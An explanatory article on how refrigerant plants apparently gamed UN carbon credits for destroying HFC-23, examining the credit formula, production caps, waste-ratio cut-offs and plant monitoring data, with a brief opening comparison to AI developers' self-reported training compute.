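# Detecting HFC-23 credit gaming from chemical plant data, and what it implies for AI developers' compute reports

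## How destroying a waste gas earned carbon credits

HFC-23 credit gaming is the suspected practice, at refrigerant plants in developing countries after 2005, of making extra HFC-23 (trifluoromethane), a powerful greenhouse gas, to earn money by destroying it. The plants produced HCFC-22 (chlorodifluoromethane), a refrigerant also used to make plastics such as PTFE. Every plant that makes HCFC-22 also makes a little HFC-23, which has hardly any buyers. Under a United Nations carbon market, a plant that burned its HFC-23 earned tradable credits, and the credits could bring in more money than the refrigerant. Around 2010, analysts examined the production figures that the plants had filed with the UN and argued that managers were adjusting both their output and their waste to suit the credit rules.

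Developers of large AI models report how many arithmetic operations (FLOP) they used in training, and some laws attach duties to models above a set threshold. Outsiders mostly see the developers' own figures, just as they mostly saw the chemical plants' own figures. All the tests that analysts ran on the chemical data compare a plant's reported numbers with the numbers that the rules made profitable, so the rules need explaining first.

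### From chloroform to HFC-23

A plant makes HCFC-22 by reacting chloroform (CHCl₃) with hydrogen fluoride, using a catalyst. Fluorine atoms replace chloroform's three chlorine atoms one at a time, and each swap releases a molecule of hydrogen chloride. One swap gives HCFC-21 (CHCl₂F), two give HCFC-22 (CHClF₂) and three give HFC-23 (CHF₃). Some molecules always undergo the third swap, so making HCFC-22 also produces some HFC-23.

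A mixture of vapours leaves the reactor, and the plant separates them by boiling point. The IPCC, the UN's climate science body, describes what happens to each in *HFC-23 Emissions from HCFC-22 Production*. Chloroform, which boils at 61 °C, and HCFC-21, at 8.9 °C, go back to the reactor. HCFC-22, at −41 °C, becomes the product. HFC-23 boils at −82 °C and comes off as a vapour, which plants usually vent to the air. The US environmental regulator, EPA (2015), says plants can also capture it for a limited number of uses or destroy it. The uses include ultra-cold refrigeration, fire extinguishing and semiconductor etching, according to TEAP (2007), the expert panel that advises governments on the Montreal Protocol on ozone. TEAP puts total demand in certain countries around 2000 at only 50 to 100 tonnes.

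Venting cost nothing and, in developing countries, broke no rule, since HFC-23 is not toxic. It does trap heat. Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, one tonne of HFC-23 counted as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, a figure from the IPCC's assessment of 1995. (The IPCC's later value is 14,800.)

Everything below depends on the waste ratio, w, which is the tonnes of HFC-23 formed per tonne of HCFC-22 made, given as a percentage. The usual range is 1.4 to 4%. TEAP expected large producers in rich countries to run at 2 to 2.5% or less, and producers in developing countries at 2.8 to 4%. Ratios tended to be highest at "swing" plants, which can switch between HCFC-22 and older refrigerants called CFCs. Their design is a compromise between the two processes, so operators find them harder to tune. Plants that joined the UN scheme reported a wider range, from 0.9 to 5.4%, according to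 *Implications of the establishment of new hydrochlorofluorocarbon-22 (HCFC-22) facilities* (2011), a paper by the secretariat of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC).

Part of that spread comes from the equipment and part from how operators run it. The UN's CDM Meth Panel, in its *Note on AM0001 "Incineration of HFC 23 Waste Streams"*, attributes changes in the ratio at a single plant to the plant's load, the type and age of the catalyst, and other operating factors. So an operator can raise or lower the ratio within limits. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) cites one large, advanced plant that got the ratio down to 1.37%, but notes that process tuning cannot eliminate HFC-23 altogether.

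Without credits, a manager has a mild reason to lower the waste ratio, because HFC-23 uses up chloroform and hydrogen fluoride that could have become product. The panel makes this point about fluorine in particular in its note. Given molecular weights of 70 for HFC-23 and 86.47 for HCFC-22, a waste ratio of 3% means that about 3.6% of the chloroform that reacts ends up in HFC-23, along with about 5% of the fluorine. That is worth saving, but a plant's survival doesn't depend on it. The credits gave managers a much stronger incentive to raise the ratio.

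### The Clean Development Mechanism

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012. The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) let them meet part of a target by buying credits from projects that reduced emissions in developing countries. Each credit, formally a "certified emission reduction", stood for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent avoided, and let the government or company that bought it emit one more tonne at home. World emissions stayed the same if the project really avoided the tonne, but rose if the tonne would never have existed without the credit.

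An Executive Board set up under the Protocol supervised the scheme. A project's owner wrote a design document describing the monitoring plan and the baseline, meaning what would have happened without the project. An accredited outside organisation checked the document, the host government approved the project, and the Board registered it. The owner also had to show that the project was "additional", meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the income from credits. HFC-23 projects passed this test easily. Munnings and colleagues knew of no plant in a developing country that had installed destruction equipment outside the CDM.

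Each type of project had a rulebook for calculating credits, which the Board's Methodologies Panel, a group of technical experts, drafted and revised. The Board approved AM0001, the rulebook for burning HFC-23, in July 2003, based on a proposal from a plant in Ulsan, South Korea.

Once a project was running, it filed monitoring reports, which the UN published. For an HFC-23 project, these normally gave the tonnes of HFC-23 destroyed, the tonnes of HCFC-22 produced and the credits claimed for the period. They included HCFC-22 output because the limits in AM0001 depend on it, so anyone checking a claim needed that figure. The CDM Executive Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline methodology AM0001* (2006) lists HCFC-22 output as reference data for checking the cut-off condition. Analysts later used this enforcement data to question the rules themselves.

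The HFC-23 figure was more reliable than the HCFC-22 figure. The rules required plants to measure the same flow of HFC-23 with two meters at once and use the lower reading. An accredited body recalibrated the meters (every six months, under version 5), and the plant checked the gas's purity monthly. The HCFC-22 figure came from the plant's own production records.

By April 2011, nineteen HFC-23 projects had registered: eleven in China, five in India and one each in Argentina, Mexico and South Korea. According to the 2011 UNFCCC paper, these projects had received 277 million credits, 48% of all the credits the CDM had issued.

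### The formula and its two limits

The credits for one year come from a short equation, here with simplified symbols:

credits = (Q − B) × 11,700 − E − L

Q is the tonnes of HFC-23 the plant destroyed, calculated as the metered mass of waste gas times its purity. B is the part that the law required the plant to destroy. No host country had such a law, so B was zero. A government that ordered its plants to burn all their HFC-23 would have eliminated their credits, so host countries had a reason not to regulate. E covers emissions from the destruction process: HFC-23 that escapes unburned, the fuel, and the carbon in the HFC-23 itself, which leaves the furnace as 0.63 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of gas. L, for leakage, covers emissions elsewhere, from making the electricity and steam the plant buys and from trucking the leftover sludge to landfill.

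E and L together come to only 3 to 4 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of HFC-23 destroyed, against a gain of 11,700, according to the UNFCCC secretariat's *Issues arising from the implementation of potential project activities* (2005). A plant therefore earned about 11,700 credits per tonne burned.

That is an obvious invitation to make more HFC-23, and the people who wrote AM0001 saw it. The text of the rulebook includes a limit meant to exclude "manipulating the production process to increase the quantity of waste". In versions 3 to 5, which governed most of the projects, the limit has this form:

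Q ≤ w₀ × H

Here H is the HCFC-22 output that counts for credits, and w₀ is the waste ratio that counts. A plant could destroy more HFC-23 than the right-hand side allows, but it earned no credits for the excess. Version 5 of the CDM Executive Board's *Revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* defines H and w₀ from the plant's own past operation.

H is the lower of the plant's output in the current year and its production cap, which is its highest annual output in its last three years of operation from 2000 through 2004. Swing plants could also count their past CFC output toward the cap, converted into an equivalent quantity of HCFC-22, which gave some of them a higher cap than their HCFC-22 output alone would have.

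The cut-off ratio, w₀, is the lowest annual waste ratio from the three most recent years of operation up to 2004, or 3%, whichever is lower. A plant without adequate records got 1.5%. Carbon Market Watch's *Revision to AM0001 to address methodological issues* gives figures from the plants' design documents. Changshu Haike in China had ratios of 1.87%, 1.64% and 1.84% in 2002, 2003 and 2004, so its cut-off was 1.64%. Shandong Dongyue, also in China, had 2.59%, 2.47% and 2.37%, so its cut-off was 2.37%. Quimobásicos in Mexico had 2.46%, 2.53% and 2.44%, so its cut-off was 2.44%. A fourth plant recorded 5.44% in 2003, and for plants like that the 3% ceiling set the cut-off.

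Versions 1 and 2 of the rulebook were looser because they had no production cap. They limited credits to the plant's lowest historical ratio, with a maximum of 4%, multiplied by its HCFC-22 output that year, so every additional tonne of HCFC-22 earned more credits. The Board suspended the rulebook in September 2004, after two projects had applied under it, and invited public comment. Some commenters pointed out that if credits sold for enough, a producer could profit by making unwanted HCFC-22 and releasing it into the air, just to have more HFC-23 to burn. The Methodologies Panel proposed the production cap that November, and the Board agreed to it in December. The Board also restricted the scheme to plants that had operated for at least three years between 2000 and 2004, so that nobody would build a new plant for the credits. Much later, after the controversy, version 6 lowered the creditable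 ratio to 1%.

### What the credits were worth

If a plant makes 10,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 in a year, within its production cap, and runs at its cut-off ratio of 3%, it produces 300 tonnes of HFC-23. Burning all of it earns 300 × 11,700 = 3.51 million credits.

At 10 US dollars a credit, one of the prices the UNFCCC secretariat used in its 2005 calculations, those credits are worth $35.1 million. The same paper reported a market price of $1 to $2 per kilogram for HCFC-22, so the plant's HCFC-22 sells for $10 to $20 million. It gave a cost of $4 to $6 per kilogram for destroying HFC-23, or $1.2 to $1.8 million for the 300 tonnes. After that cost, the plant makes over $33 million from destroying its waste gas. At $5 a credit, the credits still bring in $17.6 million, about as much as the HCFC-22.

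Estimates for real plants give similar proportions. TEAP estimated that the plants that had joined or were about to, which together made some 255,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, would earn $264 to $880 million from credits and $255 to $510 million from refrigerant sales. Estimates of the equipment cost range from $2–8 million in TEAP's report to about $13.6 million in the paper by Munnings and colleagues, but at a credit price of $10 even the high figure is less than six months of credit revenue in the example. Carbon Market Watch estimates that running the furnace costs less than $0.10 per credit.

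China, where most of the money went, taxed revenue from HFC-23 credits at 65% and paid the proceeds into a fund for energy efficiency. In the example, the plant keeps $12.3 million of the $35.1 million, or between $10.5 and $11.1 million after paying to destroy the gas. At the low end of the price range, that still roughly doubles its income from HCFC-22. Munnings and colleagues report that every eligible plant joined the scheme despite the tax. A proportional tax reduces the reward for each extra credit, but plants still gain by earning more credits, and the remaining reward can still be very large.

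A manager's day-to-day decisions depend on how much the next tonne would earn, which changes abruptly at each of the two limits. The table shows these earnings for a plant with a 3% cut-off at $10 a credit, before tax and destruction costs.

| Position of the plant in the credit year | One more tonne of HCFC-22 at the current ratio | One more tonne of HFC-23 from the same HCFC-22 |
|---|---|---|
| Output under the cap, ratio under the cut-off (2.5%) | about 293 credits, $2,925 | 11,700 credits, $117,000 |
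| Output under the cap, ratio at or above the cut-off | 351 credits, $3,510 | nothing |
| Cap used up, ratio at or above the cut-off until then | nothing | nothing |

In the top right cell, forming an additional tonne of HFC-23 uses raw material that could have made about 1.24 tonnes of HCFC-22, worth at most about $2,500. The plant earns $117,000 in credits for that tonne, or about $41,000 after the Chinese tax. The reward drops to zero at the cut-off, and any further HFC-23 loses the plant money.

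The incentive changed nearly as abruptly at the production cap. Up to the cap, each tonne of HCFC-22 earned $3,510 of credits on top of its sale price of $1,000 to $2,000. Each tonne beyond it earned only the sale price. A plant that reached the cap entered a credit-free period until its next credit year began. Read literally, however, the inequality applies to the year's totals, so a plant that reached its cap with a ratio below the cut-off could still earn some credits on further HFC-23 until it reached the year's limit. A plant that had kept to its cut-off all along would already have reached that limit.

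### What the limits predict

Suppose first that a manager ignores the credits and runs the plant only to sell refrigerant. This has two implications for the figures in the monitoring reports.

Output should gradually rise past the production cap, because the cap dates from 2000–2004 and the market kept growing afterward. HCFC-22 consumption in developing countries, for refrigerants and as raw material together, went from about 350,000 tonnes in 2005 to 558,000 in 2009. New plants, which could not earn credits, took some of that growth, but the older plants could also produce more. TEAP estimated that the caps totaled about 265,000 tonnes a year and that the plants subject to them could make 345,000 to 365,000, so on average a plant at its cap was using about three quarters of its capacity. Individual plants would vary, with some well past their caps and others below them because they had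 lost customers or had a bad year.

The waste ratio should be above the cut-off by varying amounts. The Board set the cut-off at the lowest of three annual values, so the ratio in an ordinary year is higher. The three-year average exceeded the lowest year by 0.14 percentage points at Changshu Haike, 0.11 at Shandong Dongyue and 0.04 at Quimobásicos. Plants whose past ratios were well over 3% would have been further above the cut-off, because the ceiling lowered the ratio they could earn credits for but did not change how their reactors ran. The gap should also vary from one monitoring report to the next as load and catalyst age change. A plant that had improved its process since 2004 might even fall below its cut-off.

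If a manager maximised credits instead, output would reach the production cap every year and then stop, or slow down, until the next credit year opened. TEAP anticipated this in 2007, before there was much data, writing that paying less to plants below their ceiling "could encourage otherwise unnecessary production" and might lead to some interesting scheduling decisions towards the end of each year. Each plant's credit year started on the date its own crediting period began, which was in August at one plant, December at another and May at a third. A halt that follows the credit calendar therefore looks different from a seasonal dip in demand for refrigerants, which would hit all plants at about the same time.

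A profit-seeking plant would halt at its cap only if its margin on HCFC-22 alone had become thin or negative. If the refrigerant still sold for more than it cost to make, the plant would keep producing without the credits. Margins may well have been that low in China. Carbon Market Watch cites a trade magazine's report that the price there fell from 15,000 to 8,000 yuan a tonne in 2008, and that two factories called production at the new price unprofitable. The credits may have helped to cause the fall, since a plant that earns $3,510 a tonne on its waste can afford to sell its refrigerant below cost, although TEAP had expected producers mostly to keep their prices and pocket the difference. A plant that halts at its cap was probably making its last tonnes before the cap for the credits. A plant that continues past the cap may be just as interested in credits but also able to sell its refrigerant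 at a profit.

An operator seeking the most credits would hold the waste ratio a small safety margin above the cut-off, because falling short loses far more money than overshooting. In the example plant, ending the year at 2.9% means 10 tonnes too little HFC-23, or 117,000 lost credits worth $1.17 million. Ending it at 3.1% means 10 tonnes too much, which costs $40,000 to $60,000 to destroy and wastes raw material for HCFC-22 worth perhaps $25,000 at most. Across many plants with different histories and catalysts, this behaviour would show up as ratios packed into a narrow band above each plant's own limit, whereas the ratios of unaffected plants would be scattered.

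In 2010, analysts accused managers of actually running their plants this way, which did not require falsifying any numbers. False reporting was a separate possibility. A plant below its cap and above its cut-off would have gained 351 credits for each tonne of HCFC-22 that it recorded but did not produce.

### The base years

Both limits were based on the plants' own past performance, so they were only as reliable as that record. Munnings and colleagues point out that the CDM's rules for HFC-23 became public in 2003, but the period for measuring past performance ran until the end of 2004. For more than a year, a manager could therefore increase a plant's future credits by raising its output or its waste ratio. Munnings and colleagues cite the legal scholar Michael Wara (2008) for evidence that plants did increase their HFC-23 during that period in one of these ways.

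Most projects outside India chose a seven-year crediting period, with the option of renewing it twice. At a 3% cut-off, one extra tonne of HCFC-22 in the best base year raised the cap by a tonne in each of those seven years. If the plant later produced up to the higher cap, it would have earned 2,457 more credits in total, worth about $24,600 at $10 each. To raise the cap, the manager had to find a use for only one extra tonne of refrigerant.

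The ratio was harder to inflate than the output. The production cap uses the highest annual output of three years, so one year of high output is enough to raise it. The cut-off uses the lowest annual ratio of three years, so a plant could raise it only by having been wasteful in all three, most of which came before AM0001 existed.

Timing also weakens the case on output. Nobody formally proposed a production cap until November 2004, and the first two versions of AM0001 had none. A manager who wanted to raise the cap through real production had only a few weeks, unless he had guessed that the Board would base it on recent output. Plants could also have raised it by overstating their historical output, which they reported in design documents submitted after the rule was known. But growth would produce a peak in 2004 too. HCFC-22 consumption in developing countries tripled between 2000 and 2005,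 and in a market like that an honest plant's last year is normally its best. A 2004 peak alone is therefore weak evidence of gaming.

Inflated base years would, however, change what output to expect from a plant. If the cap were set above normal demand, a plant that ignored the credits would produce less than the cap, while one maximising credits would raise production to reach it. If the market had outgrown the cap, a plant that ignored the credits would exceed it, while one maximising credits would limit production to the cap. In both cases, annual output that lands on the cap is suspicious.

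## The pattern in HCFC-22 output: production that stopped at the credit limit

In 2010 the campaign group CDM Watch, now Carbon Market Watch, compared the plants' production with their caps, using only documents the UN had already published. It set out the results in a formal request, AM_REV_0186, asking the Methodologies Panel to revise AM0001. *Ethically Bankrupt* (2010), a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency, another campaign group, dates the request to 8 March 2010 in a footnote and to April in the main text.

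### The 2010 data set

The request covered all 19 projects then registered. For the 17 that had received credits by 10 February 2010, CDM Watch collected the monitoring reports that gave both the HFC-23 formed and the HCFC-22 produced. It gave the number of these reports as 163 in one passage and 162 in another. It took each plant's cap and cut-off ratio, and most of the base-year figures behind them, from the design documents.

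The reports are hard to compare because some cover less than a month and others nearly half a year, so an analyst has to add several together to get a plant's output for one credit year. The Methodologies Panel noted the same problem in a November 2010 study for the CDM Executive Board. The Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues (AM0001)* mentions differences in format, terminology and period length, especially between countries.

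The HCFC-22 figures also rest on the plants' own records, and one rough check on them gave an odd result. *REV0186* (2010), a follow-up note by Carbon Market Watch, compared the plants' figures for 2002 with national ones. Governments had reported 175,000 tonnes of HCFC-22 production for all developing countries. Thirteen of the CDM plants claimed a total of 147,000 tonnes, which left about 27,000 tonnes for at least eight others. The thirteen would have averaged 11,300 tonnes each and the others 3,400 at most. This difference could mean that governments had reported too little or that some plants had overstated their past output, which could have raised their caps. But five of the eight were swing plants, which may have been making mostly CFCs in 2002, so it is only a reason for caution.

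### Yearly totals

CDM Watch divided each plant's HCFC-22 output in each credit year by its cap. The result was very often 100% or a few per cent more, and several plants repeated it year after year. The group thought this was very unlikely to be chance.

A careful manager would also aim for a small overshoot. If a plant with a cap of 10,000 tonnes and a 3% cut-off finishes the year 1% short, it loses 35,100 credits, worth $351,000 at $10 each. If it finishes 1% over, it has made an extra 100 tonnes of refrigerant, which sells for $100,000 to $200,000, perhaps at a small loss.

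EIA adds that several of these plants had made lower or more variable amounts before they could earn credits. The lower amounts don't indicate gaming, because the cap is by definition the highest output of the base years. The steadier output afterwards is more suggestive, but there are only three years of earlier data per plant to compare it with.

Projects 115 and 807 produced less HCFC-22 than their caps for several years. CDM Watch saw this as another flaw in the rules, because nothing stopped these plants from raising production just to earn credits. It suggested that the managers had not noticed the incentive or did not want to act on it. Project 807's managers are unlikely to have missed it, since CDM Watch also lists the project among the plants that kept their waste ratio at or just above the cut-off. They may have understood the rules but lacked the equipment or customers to make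 more HCFC-22.

### Project 767, day by day

CDM Watch illustrated the stoppages by plotting the daily output of project 767, at the Zhonghao Chenguang Research Institute of Chemical Industry in Zigong, Sichuan. The project's credit year runs from 1 May to 30 April.

The plant made a fairly steady 15 to 20 tonnes of HCFC-22 a day until it reached its cap. After that it cut production, and in April 2008 it shut down. Each year it resumed on 1 May, the first day it could earn credits again.

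The UN's records of credits fit this account. The table uses the amounts for five monitoring periods from the project's public file, UNFCCC's *HFC23 Decomposition Project at Zhonghao Chenguang Research Institute of Chemical Industry*. The last two columns are calculations, and the final one assumes a cut-off ratio of 3%, at which each tonne of HCFC-22 earns 351 credits.

| Monitoring period | Days | Credits issued | Credits per day | Implied HCFC-22, tonnes per day |
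|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May to 25 May 2007 | 25 | 136,661 | 5,466 | 15.6 |
| 26 November 2007 to 25 February 2008 | 92 | 603,107 | 6,556 | 18.7 |
| 1 May to 25 October 2008 | 178 | 1,100,871 | 6,185 | 17.6 |
| 1 May to 25 July 2009 | 86 | 496,456 | 5,773 | 16.4 |
| 26 July to 25 December 2009 | 153 | 951,731 | 6,220 | 17.7 |

In all five periods, the implied output falls within the range that CDM Watch reported. The credits and the output figures come from the same monitoring reports, so this agreement is not independent proof. However, the plant could earn those credits only by passing the matching amount of HFC-23 through its meters.

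The credits also give a rough date for when the plant would reach its cap. Munnings and colleagues list the project's projected income as 2.1 million credits a year, which should be close to the maximum under its cap. At its May to October 2008 pace, the plant would have earned that many in about 340 days, by early April 2009, about 25 days before the next credit year. The April 2008 shutdown came at the same point in the previous credit year.

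The plant was idle for 25 days. At 17 tonnes a day, it lost 425 tonnes of refrigerant output, about 7% of a year's production. At $1 to $2 a kilogram, it gave up $0.4 to $0.9 million in sales, compared with about $21 million a year before tax from credits at $10 each. That suggests a thin margin on the refrigerant alone.

Trouble with the furnace need not have stopped the plant. On 6 and 7 July 2007 the operator shut the furnace down, and the plant went on making HCFC-22 as normal and vented the HFC-23, as DNV's *Response to request for review* (2008) recounts. (DNV was the accredited firm that checked the project's claims.)

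### How many plants stopped

In July 2010, the CDM Meth Panel gave its own count from the monitoring reports. Twelve plants stopped production when they reached the cap, two made less than their cap and six made more.

Those numbers add up to 20, but the panel wrote in the same note that 22 projects were registered, and in November it gave the number as 19. Munnings and colleagues get 20 by counting the South Korean project twice, because it used different versions of the rulebook in different crediting periods. The panel may have done the same. The panel did not name the twelve plants or say how long each stopped, in how many years, or whether output fell to zero or only dropped. Two of the registered projects had joined under the first versions of AM0001, which had no production cap, so a pause at those plants would need another explanation.

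Even so, the group that had drafted the rulebook found the pattern at more than half the plants. By November it had softened its tone, confirming CDM Watch's allegations for the specific cases but adding that they were "not universal behavior of all CDM plants", since some projects did the opposite. It also suggested that output might have stopped at the cap for innocent reasons, either because of annual maintenance or because the cap reflected high production in the base years.

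### Maintenance, capacity and demand

Chemical plants have to stop for repairs, and a manager who can choose the date will choose days that earn no credits. Project 767 stopped for 25 days, a plausible length for an annual overhaul. If repairs fully explain the stop, the credits changed its date but not how much HCFC-22 the plant made that year.

Maintenance explains the other details at project 767 less well. An overhaul usually means stopping the equipment, but in some years the plant only cut production. A plant with orders to fill would also restart once repairs were finished, whereas this one waited until 1 May every year. The length of the stops would be a good way to tell whether maintenance or the credit cap caused them. Overhauls should take about the same time each year, and about as long as they did before the credits began. A stop caused by the cap should be longer in years when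 the plant reaches its cap early and shorter when it reaches it late.

The panel's point about capacity applies to the yearly totals. The base years were a period of rapid growth, and 14 of the 19 plants had their highest output in the last of them. If a plant was already running at full capacity in 2004, its cap equals that capacity, and its output will be about 100% of the cap in every later year it runs at full capacity, even if its managers never consider credits.

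Full capacity can explain output that stays at the cap if the plant never pauses. But a plant that reaches its cap weeks before the year ends has spare capacity, and project 767 had about 7%. The other plants in the group probably had more, since TEAP estimated that the caps were about three quarters of what the plants could make. Busy plants also usually increase their output over time. Archie McCulloch, a specialist in HFC-23 emissions, suggested to Munnings and colleagues that a single plant might raise its emissions by up to 25% in five years by running longer, changing operating conditions and removing bottlenecks. Full capacity is therefore not enough to explain output that stays at 100% of the cap for several years in a growing market.

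A reviewer for the Board had already found a useful check. One plant's best base year was 36,476 tonnes, or about 3,040 tonnes a month. The reviewer asked SGS, another accredited checking firm, whether the plant had produced more than that in every month since the furnace opened. A plant that regularly exceeds this monthly rate must either pass its cap or stop production before the year ends.

Demand is harder to judge because people used it to argue both ways. The Chinese market was weak in 2008. The price of HCFC-22 had fallen by almost half, and according to the CDM Executive Board summary, plants in China ran at only 60 to 70% of capacity, whether or not they earned credits. Idle equipment alone is therefore not a sign of gaming. Across developing countries, output for refrigerants and similar uses peaked in 2007 and fell the next year, but growth in HCFC-22 for plastics made up the difference.

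A slump could lead a manager to cut output, but it doesn't by itself explain why a plant would wait until it reached its cap, or restart on the first day of the credit year. Together with the credits, it helps explain why a plant would stop at its cap, since selling the refrigerant without credits was no longer profitable. A plant that ignored the credits would probably have made less than its cap in such a market, so weak demand makes totals at 100% of the cap look more like an effect of the credits.

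The slump did not stop every plant either. Changshu Haike, project 1105, used up its cap before December 2008 but kept its output in the usual range until the following April, although it could earn no credits in those five months. If it filled its cap in the first seven months of its credit year and ran steadily, it made about 1.7 times its cap that year. Its managers evidently found refrigerant worth selling without credits, even after the price had collapsed.

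The World Bank argued the opposite in August 2010, attributing the higher output to growing demand for HCFC-22 in cooling, as Inside Climate News' *World Bank Caught in Controversy Over Suspect Carbon Credits* reported. It also pointed out that China as a whole made far more HCFC-22 than the CDM plants did, according to Eco-Business' *W.Bank defends controversial HFC carbon-cut plants*. The Bank had a financial interest, having contracted in 2006 to buy almost 130 million credits from two of the Chinese plants. But CDM Watch agreed that demand clearly exceeded the CDM plants' output, which it estimated at only about a third of the world's HCFC-22.

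Strong demand explains why the six plants exceeded their caps, but makes it harder to explain why the twelve stopped at theirs. A plant with buyers and spare capacity has no commercial reason to stop unless it needs the credits to make further sales worthwhile.

Some Board members asked for figures that could have settled much of this. They wanted monthly and annual output and sales from 2000 onward, and whether the plants had sold all their HCFC-22 or had stored or destroyed some. A plant that sells from stock during a stoppage, for example, has not stopped for lack of orders. Plants whose output had grown faster than the market had to explain why the Board should not treat the growth as inflating the baseline.

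Project 767's claim for July to December 2009 drew four requests for review. The operator replied with a letter and industry statistics, and the UN issued the 951,731 credits on 29 November 2010, according to the UNFCCC file.

### Lining up stoppages with credit years

The different starting dates of the credit years help test the seasonal and market-wide explanations, because a lull in sales or a national slump would slow all the Chinese plants at once. Of the 12 projects that Munnings and colleagues list, two each started in January, April, May and December, and one each in June, August, September and November.

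If the credits caused the stoppages, output should dip in the last weeks of each plant's own credit year. The dip should come in December for a plant whose credit year starts in January, in April for project 767, and in August for a plant whose credit year starts in September.

An analyst could run the test in three steps:

1. For each plant and credit year, divide output in the final month by average monthly output over the other eleven.
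2. Average that figure across the plants.
3. Repeat the calculation with each of the other eleven months as a pretend year-end, and again with the years before the plants earned credits.

If plants stopped production at the credit limit, output should dip only at the end of each plant's actual credit year, and only in years with credits. If a plant's slowest month were equally likely to be any of the twelve, the chance that three plants with different credit years were all slowest in the last month of their own credit year would be 1 in 1,728. Plants that never filled their caps, such as projects 115 and 807, are a comparison group and should have no such dip.

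CDM Watch did not make this comparison in its request, and the panel reported none in its November summary. Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, concluded that the total amount of HCFC-22 the plants made "appears to be determined mainly by CDM rules". Munnings and colleagues cite the same article for individual projects that cut or stopped production once they could earn no more credits. The comparison across plants therefore seems possible, but no result is known.

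It would also not rule out maintenance as the explanation, since a manager who schedules repairs for the weeks after the cap is reached would produce the same dips. And it needs monthly or daily output, because a monitoring report that covers 178 days, like one from project 767, would not show a three-week stop. The monthly figures that Board members requested in 2010 would have been detailed enough.

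## The pattern in the waste ratio: less HFC-23 when no credits could be earned

A plant may have good reasons to pause HCFC-22 production once a year, such as repairs. Apart from earning credits, it has no commercial reason to form more HFC-23 than it must, so the waste ratio is a better guide to managers' intentions than the pauses are. An analyst can calculate the ratio from any monitoring report that gives the tonnes of HFC-23 burned and HCFC-22 produced.

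### Ratios before and after the credits began

The design documents for 18 of the 19 registered projects list past waste ratios. The annual figures for 2000 to 2004 ranged from 1.64%, at project 1105 (Changshu Haike in China) in 2003, to 5.44%, at project 193 in the same year. In its 2010 request, Carbon Market Watch calculated a weighted average of 3.21% and a simple average of 3.15%. The 3% ceiling in AM0001 was therefore close to a typical plant's ratio.

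Most plants reported much steadier ratios once they were earning credits than they had between 2000 and 2004. Eleven of the 17 projects with credits had ratios at or just above their cut-off: numbers 11, 193, 232, 306, 549, 550, 767, 807, 838, 868 and 1194.

At many plants, the ratio stayed above the cut-off by a small, steady margin, which is odd even though a ratio above the cut-off isn't suspicious in itself. Project 193 formed 5.44 tonnes of HFC-23 per 100 tonnes of HCFC-22 in 2003, but under the credit scheme its ratio stayed just above its cut-off, which could not exceed 3%. The ratio fell a long way, then stopped where any further fall would have lost the plant credits.

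The panel gave a similar interpretation in its November 2010 summary for the CDM Executive Board. It wrote that ratios had become stable and had converged towards 3% at most plants, and took this as evidence that many operators could control and lower the ratio. Plants rarely went below their cut-offs, and the panel called the credits a "strong disincentive" to any further reduction.

There are two innocent explanations for part of this pattern. Since 3% was close to the industry average, some plants would have run near it anyway. A plant may also have reached its technical best in the last base year. Project 232 (Shandong Dongyue) improved every year from 2002 to 2004, reached 2.37%, and then stayed at or just above that figure. If its cut-off of 2.37% was the lowest ratio its reactor could achieve, its later ratios would have stayed close to it whatever its managers wanted. This second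 explanation doesn't fit plants whose ratios fell a long way and then stopped at the limit.

Carbon Market Watch also found that the average ratio of 12 projects, weighted by size, fell from 2002 to 2008, although it warned that the trend was weaker in the simple average. A falling average fits the clustering, because plants that started above 3% could still lower their ratios. The decline also undermines AM0001's assumption that a plant's ratio from 2000–2004 would still be the right baseline up to 21 years later.

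### The plants that did not hold a steady ratio

The ratios for Projects 1, 3 and 115 moved above and below their cut-offs. Carbon Market Watch suggested that the plants' managers had not noticed the incentive or did not want to make more HFC-23 for money. Project 115 also produced less HCFC-22 than its cap for several years, so on both measures it appears to have been run without regard to the credit rules. These three projects are a useful comparison because they show that reported ratios could still vary a lot during the credit years.

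Project 449 was below its cut-off in its first monitoring report and above it in every later one. Carbon Market Watch asked whether the managers had started with an efficient plant, noticed how much money they were losing, and raised the ratio on purpose. That is plausible, but the only evidence of an efficient start is one low ratio from the project's first months. New furnaces often have early faults, and any HFC-23 that a plant vents while its furnace is down is missing from its reported total. The first ratio could therefore be low even if the reactor never changed.

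### Two plants that kept producing without credits

The remaining two projects, 151 (Quimobásicos in Mexico) and 1105, provide the strongest evidence. Both reached their production caps before the end of a credit year and kept making HCFC-22. They then earned nothing for HFC-23, whatever their waste ratio, until the next credit year began. Only two of the 162 monitoring reports that Carbon Market Watch counted here, one from each plant, covered an entirely credit-free period.

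The dates of the credit-free periods come from the UN's public files. UNFCCC's *Changshu Haike HFC 23 Decomposition Project* lists 1,093,047 credits for May and June 2008 and 2,380,535 for July to November. Their total, 3,473,582, is almost exactly the 3,473,385 expected for a full year. The plant had used up its year's credits in seven months and received none for December to April. UNFCCC's *Quimobásicos HFC Recovery and Decomposition Project* lists the Mexican plant's credit-free period as the last two weeks of the credit year.

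| | Project 151, Quimobásicos | Project 1105, Changshu Haike |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off ratio | 2.44% | 1.64% |
| Production cap, tonnes of HCFC-22 a year | 7,570 | 18,106.5 |
| Credit year starts | 14 June | 1 May |
| Credit-free period | 31 May to 13 June 2008 (14 days) | 1 December 2008 to 30 April 2009 (151 days) |
| Ratio before | 2.46% on average, January to March 2008 | above 1.64% |
| Ratio during | well below 2.44% | 1.1% on average |
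| Ratio after | above 2.44% | above 1.64% |

The 1.1% average comes from the CDM Meth Panel, which added that Changshu Haike's HCFC-22 output in those months was in its typical range. The entries without exact figures are based on Carbon Market Watch's description of its graphs. The group reported that both plants were significantly below their cut-offs during the credit-free periods and above them when they could earn credits. Schneider reported the same contrast in a 2011 journal article, but he also used the registered projects' data, so his result is not separate evidence.

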